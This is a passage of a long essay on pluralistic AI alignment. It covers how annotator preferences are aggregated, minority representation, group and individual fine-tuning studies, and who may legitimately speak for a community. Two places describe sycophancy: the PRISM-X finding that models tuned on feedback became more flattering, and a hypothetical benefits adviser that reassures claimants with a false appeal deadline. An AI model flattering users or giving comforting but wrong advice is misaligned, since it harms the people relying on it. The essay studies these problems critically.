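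The developer has to state who is on the jury, so outsiders can at least object to its composition. But a group with four of the twelve seats still loses a majority vote unless enough other jurors agree with it. To change the outcome on its own, it needs more seats or a different voting rule. The jurors' votes are also predicted by a model, and models often predict members of small groups poorly.

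### Giving each group its share

Proportional representation is a compromise between letting the majority take everything and ignoring group size. According to *Proportional Representation for AI*, researchers usually define it as a guarantee that every group of people with similar preferences gets a benefit at least proportional to its size. In the original example, the 40% who prefer Y should get about 40% of the answers.

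Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a test of whether a model represents groups in proportion to their size. They group annotators by favorite answer and require the model to give each favorite with a probability of at least α times the group's share. If α is 1, the probabilities must match the shares exactly. If α is 0.5, the model must give an answer favored by 40% of annotators at least 20% of the time. They prove that RLHF without the KL penalty fails the test for every α above zero, since it always gives the answer with the highest reward.

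Picking an annotator at random and giving that person's favorite answer passes perfectly. A developer who has only comparisons can't use this rule, because populations with different favorites can produce the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues instead use each answer's worst result, the smallest share of annotators who prefer it to any one rival. In the three-answer example, this is 60% for X, 40% for Y and 0% for Z. A group can't be larger than its favorite's worst result, because its members choose their favorite in every comparison. The method gives each answer a probability in proportion to this upper limit.

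| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda count (RLHF without a penalty) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Condorcet winner | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The method works perfectly here, but no method based on comparisons works perfectly in every case. With ten possible answers, none can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both meet their test and always choose the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, when there is one, so a developer has to decide how far to depart from majority rule.

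Giving each group's preferred answer in proportion to the group's size helps the minority but makes the majority worse off. Suppose 60% of users belong to a group that wants answer X, and 40% belong to a group that wants answer Y. Always giving X satisfies 60% of users. Giving X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Users who prefer Y now get it in 40% of conversations instead of never, while those who prefer X get it in 60% instead of always.

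Kim and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films that RLHF recommended beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but α was zero. The most proportional version of their method had an α of 0.49, and its recommendations won 60% of the time. When they fine-tuned a small language model on simulated preferences about writing style, α rose from 0.38 with a standard method to 0.50, and people would prefer its answers almost as often. For preferences about the level of expertise, α rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

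In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement among annotators by training a small set of reward models. For any two answers, the share of reward models that score one higher must match the share of annotators who prefer it. In the original example, five reward models would be enough, with three scoring X higher and two scoring Y higher. The developer fine-tunes a separate language model for each reward model. The system can then pick one language model at random, show users all the answers, or let them choose. If users can choose, everyone may get the answer they prefer, which no random mixture can achieve. Letting users choose works for advice, but not for a system that must produce a single ranking of job applicants.

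Some annotators will hold views that a developer doesn't want any model to express, so Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outlier reward models from the set while keeping the overall match fairly close. They define an outlier by how often it disagrees with the population, which could exclude a minority's views entirely. Suppose 20% of annotators disagree with the other 80% on every question. A reward model that fits the majority disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 20% of the time, and one that fits the minority disagrees 80% of the time. A developer who removed every reward model that disagreed more than three times as often as the best one would remove all those that fit the minority.

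### Majority rule and persistent minorities

There are good arguments for majority rule. With two options, any rule that lets 40% of people defeat 60% must count some people's votes more than others'. The majority's choice also leaves fewer people disappointed. Coyne calls majority rule the default way of settling disagreements and notes that many people think it gives even the losers a reason to accept the result.

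*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) gives a different argument for majority rule. No developer can ask everyone about everything, so Qiu treats feedback as a random sample of person-issue pairs. For yes-or-no issues, the paper examines how many pairs a developer needs before agreement with the sample is a reliable guide to agreement with the population. The number grows with the flexibility of the set of policies the developer is choosing from, since a flexible model can fit the quirks of a small sample. Halving the permitted error also takes about four times as many pairs.

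With enough judgments, the policy that agrees with the most of them comes close to the highest average agreement possible across the whole population. A modest sample can therefore stand in for people whom nobody asked, but this assumes that the sample is random, which paid annotators are not. For issues with three or more possible outcomes, Qiu also proves versions of Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, which show that no method can have every property one would want.

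Average agreement doesn't show how agreement is distributed across people. Suppose two towns each decide ten yes-or-no questions by majority rule, and every vote splits 60–40. In one town, different people make up the majority each time, so that each resident wins six times. In the other, the same 40% lose every time. Average agreement with the outcomes is 60% in both towns, and Qiu's guarantee applies equally to both.

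Coyne's defense applies much better to the first town. He says losers have most reason to accept a majority's decision when there are many votes on different issues, because they have other chances to win. But speakers of a minority dialect or members of a small religion may be outvoted on every question that concerns their way of life. Coyne thinks some purposes of annotation may call for weighting judgments by group when a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences.

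If training data records only that 60% chose one answer and 40% the other on each of ten questions, a developer can't tell whether the same people were in the minority every time. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that many different populations could produce the same percentages. To find a persistent minority, the developer has to record which judgments came from the same person, though it doesn't need to know who that person is. MaxMin-RLHF needs such records to sort annotators into groups.

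*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a standard that suits the second town. Over a series of decisions, each type of voter should agree with the outcomes in proportion to its share of the population. The 40% would then get their way on about four questions out of ten. It would matter which four, since they might care much more about some questions than others.

Protecting every group that loses votes would go too far. People who believe that vaccines contain microchips are also a persistent minority, and a model shouldn't tell 2% of users that they are right. Proportionality suits questions of taste or value better than questions of fact, and some minorities' demands would harm others. A developer has to decide which minorities to protect, and on which questions, before applying any of the methods. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* treats the legitimacy of a system's values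 as separate from how developers aggregate them, and who should choose the rule is a question of legitimacy.

Even a rule that everyone accepts aggregates only people's preferences, which can differ from their interests. Suppose 40% of annotators in a neighborhood want a model to recommend a same-day lender, and 60% prefer a credit union. Under a proportional rule, the model recommends the lender 40% of the time. The minority has influence in proportion to its size, but some of its members pay far more for a loan than they needed to.

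## What fine-tuning on a group's own feedback secures

A developer could fine-tune a separate model for each community using only its members' judgments, so that no majority could outvote them. This is about as inclusive as training can be, and researchers have tried it.

### Models tuned on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people through an online research platform, about half of them in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and said, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether each answer was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, and helpful. They gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer. In 85% of cases, they did not all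 give the same rating.

Many of the answers were deliberately unpleasant. The researchers generated them with a model that had no safety filtering, and sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model's answer treated the premise as true and gave reasons for it.

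Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, and 21% lower odds of giving it a higher rating for bias. Differences in odds sound larger than the differences in people's answers. For example, if 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Politics and race made no significant difference to toxicity ratings.

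The researchers then tuned separate versions of seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better- and worse-rated answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

Versions tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than versions tuned on men's. For emotional awareness, versions tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and versions tuned on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. So the choice of raters changed the models only slightly.

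It is unclear whether any group got a model that suited it better, because GPT-4o-mini scored every version by the same standard. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but that doesn't show that the groups would agree. Black participants had been more likely than white participants to call the original answers emotionally aware. The versions tuned on Black participants' ratings may reflect a different idea of emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini may have given them lower scores for it. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask Black users which version they preferred.

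### Whether the raters or the method mattered more

Ali and colleagues also pooled everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how they prepared the ratings for training. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity score compared with the untuned models.

| How the researchers prepared the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating, on the five-point scale | 0.242 |
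| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Kept every rating, reduced to three points | 0.225 |
| Kept every rating, reduced to agree or disagree | 0.198 |
| Used the most common rating of each answer | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating of each answer | 0.146 |
| Used only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). That 0.084 difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. The training algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained models to improve on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO cut it by 0.020. Other technical differences mattered about as much as who the raters were. Reducing the scale to agree or disagree made the improvement 0.044 smaller, and the two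 algorithms differed by 0.055 on emotional awareness.

Technical choices mostly had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' sex did. A group could supply every rating and still have less influence on the result than the engineer who decides how to process the ratings. This might not hold for groups that disagree more sharply than men and women did here.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information about safety. The result for averaging supports this, since one dissenter can still shift an average. The comparison with majority voting is weaker evidence than it appears from the 53% figure. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there was often a tie for the most common rating, which the researchers broke at random. This may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. The unanimous method did worst partly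 because it discarded most of the data.

### What happens to people outside the panel

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, measured how well people fare when others choose a model for them. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched samples of about 300 people each in the UK and the US to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and recruited the rest through 33 smaller national studies. All participants spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

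Most participants held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. At the start of each conversation, they saw answers from up to four of 21 models and rated each one with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

The researchers then drew panels from the US sample and gave everyone the model that the panel rated highest on average. Four kinds of panel were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample. Three others were draws of 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over. For each panel's choice, the researchers calculated the "welfare" of the whole sample, and of people who were not male, not white, or under 45. They measured welfare by people's average rating of the chosen model, or by how often people had picked it as the best of those they saw.

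Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly, and panels drawn from one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. All-male panels did worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels, however, seemed to do better for the whole sample than mixed panels, while leaving people who were not white worse off. This is probably because most of the sample was white, so an all-white panel better reflected what most people liked. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that using an all-white panel had improved the model.

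This is fairly direct evidence that a group loses something when other people give all the feedback. But the panels chose among finished models rather than training one, and the welfare figures measure how much people liked short answers, not how the answers affected them. Even a perfect panel would not have satisfied everyone, since people who compared the most popular model with others chose it first only 45% of the time.

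### Reactions to the answers on offer

A developer can recruit annotators from a group and still miss their views if none of the answers they are shown express those views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate answers produces only secular replies, annotators can't express a preference for a religious one.

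Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations. The answers varied along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and security ("survival") versus self-expression. People differed widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and toward self-expression, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people. On average, a set of four answers from one model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time.

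To test what a model could learn from such answers, the researchers had GPT-4o choose, in PRISM's conversations, whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. The tuned models expressed that value hardly more often than before, although PRISM's answers came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked one Llama model to write four answers representing diverse values for each prompt, the models tuned on choices among these answers beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

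Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how people disagree. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice, which can show whether they liked an answer's content or only its tone.

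Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can have diverse participants but let them express only a narrow range of opinions. Fine-tuning passes on to a model only the reactions of the members who took part, to the answers they saw, on the prompts someone chose. Ali and colleagues' participants typically spent about ten minutes rating answers about gender. Their ratings are some evidence of which insults women notice, but not of what women want from a model that gives pension advice.

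### A warm answer and a correct one

Suppose a developer tunes a benefits adviser entirely on feedback from people who claim benefits. One prompt reads, "They've stopped my payments. What can I do?" The office allows 30 days to appeal. The claimants compare two answers:

- **Answer A:** "I'm so sorry. This must be frightening, and it isn't your fault. You have 90 days to appeal, so look after yourself first."
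- **Answer B:** "You have 30 days from the date on the letter. Send the appeal form now."

Seventy of 100 claimants choose A. It is kinder, and most of them don't know the deadline. The developer trains the model on their choices, and it learns to give answers like A. Later, 1,000 people whose payments have stopped ask it for advice, and 300 of them wait more than 30 days. If half of those 300 would have won their appeals, 150 people lose money they were entitled to.

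The developer recruited the right group and recorded its choices accurately, and no outside majority overruled them. The model answers the way most claimants prefer, but it has made some of them poorer. Preferences and interests can differ in other settings too, but here the claimants would probably reject A themselves if they knew the deadline.

The developer can still learn from the claimants' choice. A cold reply may discourage people from appealing at all, and claimants know better than the developer how such replies feel. The best answer would combine A's tone with B's deadline, but nobody showed them that answer. The developer could have a benefits lawyer remove answers with false information before claimants choose among the rest.

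*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people reward such warmth. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. Models tuned on PRISM's feedback were more flattering than untuned ones and acted more like a friend, according to a language model that scored each conversation. Among answers of similar length, one extra point for sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. The increase for specificity was larger, at 4.88 points, but a specific answer can still be wrong, for example by giving an incorrect deadline.

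### Membership and standpoint

Some claimants would have spotted the mistake. One who had missed a deadline, met others in the same position and helped them appeal would know the rules, and might also know that offices often explain them badly. Philosophers call this kind of understanding a standpoint. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, set out three claims that defenders of the idea share:

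- What people are in a position to know depends partly on their social situation.
- People achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on the oppression a group faces and resisting it. Being born into the group is not enough.
- A standpoint often gives people better knowledge of some subjects, including how institutions treat the group.

An outsider can achieve a standpoint by doing this work with the group's members, and a member who has never done it may lack one. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of praise for a "Strong Black Woman". Someone with the relevant standpoint may recognize the praise as a harmful stereotype, while a Black woman who lacks that standpoint might take it as a compliment.

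Developers usually recruit by membership, because a platform can filter people by age or ethnicity but not by what they have worked out with others. Annotators then judge answers quickly and alone, so they don't have the shared reflection that produces a standpoint. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* describes a project that came closer to including this reflection. According to Mushkani (2026), the project worked with 30 community organizations over two years to improve an image generator's pictures of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes such places good and reduced them in workshops to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. They then compared pairs of images by those criteria 37,710 times.

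People preferred the tuned model's images to the original's more often than the reverse, though many comparisons were judged neutral. Mushkani objects that the project used majority voting to turn the judgments into simple preferences. A neutral judgment might have meant that a picture could not show whether a place was safe, or that the place was comfortable but hard to reach in a wheelchair. The training data could not record such reasons.

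Activists and advisers recruited for their standpoint may, like the volunteer crop reporters, be well informed without being typical. Someone also has to decide who has achieved a standpoint, and a developer could favor people who are easy to work with.

### Finding harms that outsiders miss

Group feedback is worth collecting despite its limits. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite systems that wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic, and others that fail to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech. They argue that disagreement among annotators can improve a system's accuracy as well as its fairness, even on tasks that seem to have objective answers. Checking a medical chatbot for dangerous advice, for instance, requires knowing how different patients would understand the advice.

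A panel's membership can greatly affect whether it catches an insult. Suppose 10% of the general public would recognize an insult in an answer, compared with 60% of the group it targets. If three annotators judge the answer independently, the chance that at least one recognizes the insult is about 27% for a panel drawn from the general public and 94% for a panel drawn from the targeted group.

| Panel of three | Chance that at least two object | Chance that at least one objects |
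|---|---|---|
| From the general public | 3% | 27% |
| From the targeted group | 65% | 94% |

With majority voting, a public panel would almost never catch the insult, while a panel from the group usually would. If a single objection were enough to flag it, the public panel would catch it about a quarter of the time, but this rule would also produce more false alarms. Drawing the panel from the group helps under either rule, even though 40% of the group's own members would miss the insult.

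People can often tell when an answer insults them, whereas the claimants in the benefits example couldn't tell from the text that the deadline was wrong. Group feedback is therefore likely to be better at catching contempt than bad advice.

### Tuning for groups or for individuals

A developer with a separate model for each group has to decide which one each user gets. Assigning models by race or sex would treat users as typical members of their group, and many aren't. If 40% of white participants found an answer emotionally aware, Ali and colleagues' estimate implies that about 49% of similar Black participants would, so a user's race is a very poor guide to what they will think of the answer. Members of the same group also agreed only moderately about toxicity, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

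Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing for stereotyping with questions that different groups answer alike. If a model gives each group a different answer to those questions, the differences aren't real. Letting users choose a model themselves would avoid some of this stereotyping, but they would still have only a few ready-made versions to choose from.

Personalization avoids group labels by learning from each user's own feedback. *PRISM-X* compared four versions of Llama: an untuned one, one tuned on everyone's pooled feedback, one tuned to each individual, and one given a written description of the user. Because each person provided little data, the individually tuned model first learned patterns that many people share, then the mix of those patterns that fit each person.

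| Version | Share of first choices | Average rating out of 100, compared with untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from pooled feedback, and tuning to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Much of the pooled version's advantage came from longer answers, while the individual version still clearly outperformed the untuned one after the researchers adjusted for length. Answers based on descriptions that gave only demographic facts, such as age and gender, got the lowest ratings, but they were also shorter. Kirk and colleagues did not test a model tuned on a single group, so this experiment does not show where one would rank.

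Participants were also more comfortable with personalization they controlled. For acceptability, they gave 74 out of 100 to methods based on their own ratings and stated wishes, and 53 to methods that inferred their preferences from data such as demographics or chat history.

Developers can't reliably replace these individual judgments with simulated ones. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the four models. Its overall ranking nearly matched that of the participants, but it identified a given person's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

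Personalization would not have prevented the mistake about the deadline, and it could make such mistakes harder to notice because each claimant who likes reassurance would get more of it in private. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. A personal model also learns little about problems that people share. If a benefits office regularly posts its letters three weeks late, each claimant sees one late letter and may blame the mail. A developer who collected many claimants' explanations could discover the pattern, as could claimants who compared their letters.

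## Who may speak for a group, and to whom they answer

A developer that noticed the pattern in the claimants' letters might raise it with the benefits office. Suppose the office admits the delay and offers 1,000 claimants 80% of the money they lost if they all give up their right to appeal. The developer's model, trained on thousands of the claimants' messages, predicts that 900 of them would accept. The offer is good, because appeals are slow and often fail, but the developer can't accept it for them. The prediction is evidence of what most claimants would say, but none of them has agreed, and 100 would lose a right they want to keep. If the claimants had an association whose rules let its officers settle disputes, the officers could accept, even if they knew less than the developer and got worse terms.

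Salkin makes a similar distinction for informal representatives. They can influence how others see a group even if it hasn't authorized them, but they need its authorization to make concessions on its behalf. Authorization also gives them more discretion over how they speak, and sometimes entitles them to criticize members who don't honor a commitment. A group may choose a representative because that person resembles it or has served it well, but the group still has to make that choice.

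### Three jobs for an annotator

Developers who consult a group's members seldom specify whether they are asking for advice or for a decision. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the second, annotators provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. In the third, annotators have authority, so their decision gives the designers a reason to act on it even if the designers think it is mistaken.

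Each role calls for a different way of running the work.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check judgments | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending designers' judgments | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own | The majority's answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | The majority's answer is usually enough |
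| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither test suits, since people really do disagree | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither test suits, for the same reason | Decide what is fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

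Coyne thinks a group's role should depend on the question. Annotators can supply evidence about whether a dose is correct or whether a community finds certain song lyrics offensive. A developer may decide on its own whether a model's tone is cheerful or neutral, because it owns the product. There is a stronger case for giving a group authority over whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. The same community could therefore decide one question and only advise on another.

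OpenAI's researchers designed InstructGPT's annotation for the first role. They preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, scored applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts, wrote the instructions, and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. These choices make sense if the annotators' job is to copy the researchers' judgment.

Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers makes much less sense if the developer then announces that a community decided how the model behaves. For example, 100 members of a community might apply, of whom 30 agree with the researchers on 90% of test questions, 40 on 80%, and 30 on 60%, for an average of 77%. A 75% cutoff would remove the last 30 and raise the average to 84%. The developer could then truthfully report that its annotators from the community largely share its standards, but the screening would have produced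 part of that agreement.

Coyne calls a mismatch between the public description and the real process "misattribution", and compares it to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering". If the model harms someone, the developer can seem to share the blame with its annotators even though it kept nearly all the control. The InstructGPT researchers were not guilty of misattribution, since they were open about whose preferences they were following. But Coyne criticizes their instructions for telling annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard.

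Removing the screen might not be enough. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research showing that annotators, under pressure from heavy workloads and strict quality requirements, tend to put what they think the client expects ahead of their own views. A developer could recruit a group's members, promise them a free choice, and still get answers that reflect what they think the developer expects.

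### Whether a random panel can hold authority

Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any authority. A panel might, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. Coyne calls such a panel a "mini-legislature" and draws on philosophers who would choose lawmakers by lot. One objection is that the developer hires the panel and writes its questions. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions.

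The political scientist Henry Farrell is more skeptical of such panels in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* (Programmable Mutter). He uses Pitkin's account of descriptive representation to argue that a minipublic, a small body drawn by lot to resemble the public, only supplies information about the public. If OpenAI convenes one, the public has not delegated anything to the members. They can't bind the public, don't report back to it, and have probably disbanded before anyone else learns what they decided. Farrell quotes a call for proposals in which OpenAI asked for a "democratic process" to help answer questions such as how a model should present disputed views. OpenAI added that the experiments were not meant to be binding for now. The call did not cover who decides on new releases or who gets the money.

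A developer could meet part of this objection by signing a contract to follow the panel's decisions, which would give the panel the real power over the developer that Coyne requires. But the developer can consent only for itself. If a village adopts a rule that fills its council by lot, the villagers have authorized whoever is drawn. They have not authorized twelve people whose names a company draws from the village's phone book, even though those twelve may be an equally good cross-section. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept partly because jurors are chosen at random. But juries also work under laws that a legislature passed, and higher courts can correct some of their mistakes. Random selection is a reasonable way for a group to choose who will act for it, if the group has adopted the method.

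A national panel is an even weaker source of authority over a minority. If a group makes up 5% of a country, a random panel of twelve has a 54% chance of including none of its members (0.95¹² = 0.54). Coyne notes that people sometimes think minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to earn a seat.

Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han propose a different model of participation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*. They want researchers to pay more attention to lasting groups that form around a shared problem and bargain over it. Their example, from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donor families. Agreement took a decade, and most of those involved could accept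 the result, even if it did not please everyone. Because the same groups kept meeting, they could object to one proposal and then see whether the next was better.

Organized politics favors people who can organize. A patient too ill to spend ten years attending meetings might have a better chance of being heard if participants were chosen by lottery. Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement organized politics, and they admit to sharpening the contrast for the sake of argument.

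### What developers did with public input

The best-known attempt to let the public write a model's principles is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers turned the results into a list of principles, trained a model to follow it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this as a promising sign for more democratic methods.

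The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can write principles that work, but it did not give them control over Anthropic's products. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models, even though it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own. They call the project "consultative" because participants gave input but had no power over the final model.

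Voting on principles also lets the majority overrule minorities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, one team that OpenAI funded found a small group in every session who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced rules that this group strongly opposed.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reported the results of a consultation with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States.

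Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected and explained the rankings, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher or a second model then drafted changes to the Spec to reduce these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with each draft. Nobody asked the participants whether the drafts reflected what they had meant.

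OpenAI adopted some of the proposals. One clarified that the model may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the consultation. *Positive Alignment* notes that OpenAI rejected other proposals, including customized political content and erotica, because of the risks.

OpenAI may well have been right to refuse those changes. A participant who ranked one campaign message had no reason to think about a campaign that sends millions of them, each aimed at a particular voter. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about their preferences, and OpenAI weighed it against other evidence. They had no authority, because they couldn't insist on a change or appeal a refusal. OpenAI also said it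 was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released criteria for a good answer that the same participants had written or rated. Each of the 986 prompts has a full list, averaging about 15 criteria, and a short list of up to four that were popular and compatible. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included one criterion for avoiding moral or religious commentary and another for including relevant Islamic context. The short list contained neither, but it did include a criterion for mentioning the effect on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. They published both lists, so a Senegalese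 Muslim can at least see what the short one left out.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec and that staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI reports making many changes in response to public feedback, and publishing the Spec helps users work out whether a strange answer is a mistake or follows policy. This provides some of the explanation that accountability requires. The public can complain or use another product, but it cannot otherwise sanction or replace the people who approve the rules.

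Other developers have not gone much further. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) finds that, with few exceptions, current methods allow no meaningful public participation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the major companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

### When a language model applies the principles

Constitutional AI replaces annotators with a language model that applies written principles. Coyne reports that in early studies, feedback from language models produced results about as good as human feedback did, or better, at a much lower cost. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can also read and debate a list of principles far more easily than thousands of annotators' choices.

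A group can get a principle adopted without settling how the model will apply it. Suppose a community persuades a developer to include "Choose the answer that shows more respect for elders". The judging model interprets "respect" using patterns in its pretraining data. If most of that text comes from outside the community, the model may reward polite phrases and miss a local rule against contradicting an elder in public. For this reason, Coyne describes Constitutional AI as a mixture in which the principles extend the judgments of whoever wrote them, while the model supplies evidence about what their words mean.

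Even when a group writes the rules for a model, the model can interpret them according to how outsiders use the words if the group has little text in the pretraining data. If the developer let members see a sample of the model's judgments, they could catch some of these errors and reword the rules.

### Spokespeople whom nobody chose

People may treat a model as a group's spokesperson even if its developer never claims that it speaks for anyone. Salkin (2021) argues in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* that an audience makes someone an informal representative by treating them as speaking for a group. At a meeting during the Montgomery bus boycott in 1955, the mayor asked who the spokesman was, and everyone looked at Martin Luther King. King was willing to take the role, and many Black residents wanted him to, but on Salkin's account neither was necessary to make him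 a representative.

An audience can also choose a representative who doesn't know enough to speak for the group. Salkin imagines Ambor, a Black student at an American university whose classmates turn to her to learn what it is like to grow up Black in the United States, even though they know she grew up in Jamaica. Her answers may still change how they think about Black Americans, which gives her a representative's influence. Salkin calls people "conscripted" if they don't know that an audience has given them this role or don't want it. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, for example, has objected to people seeing him as a spokesperson for Black America.

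Developers can conscript people as representatives by training a model on their words. The Reddit users whose posts taught OpinionGPT to answer as a German had volunteered to answer a stranger's question, and probably did not expect to represent Germans in a model. A deaf annotator paid by the hour to rate answers might later read that "the deaf community" had shaped the product. Salkin thinks conscripted representatives can often refuse the duties that would otherwise come with their influence, for instance if those duties are too burdensome. Disowning the role is harder for an annotator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or for a Reddit user who never learns about the model.

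Salkin also sets a test that an audience should apply before it treats someone as speaking for a group. It has four parts, and a city council that asks a chatbot to respond "as a Somali tenant" to a plan to demolish some flats would struggle with all of them:

- **Knowledge:** It must be reasonable to believe that the representative knows enough about the group. The council would need evidence that the chatbot's simulated tenants resemble the real ones, and models often portray small groups poorly.
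- **Willingness:** The representative must be willing to take the role. The chatbot will produce a reply as a tenant, a landlord or the mayor, depending on the prompt, so getting a reply does not show that anyone has accepted the role.
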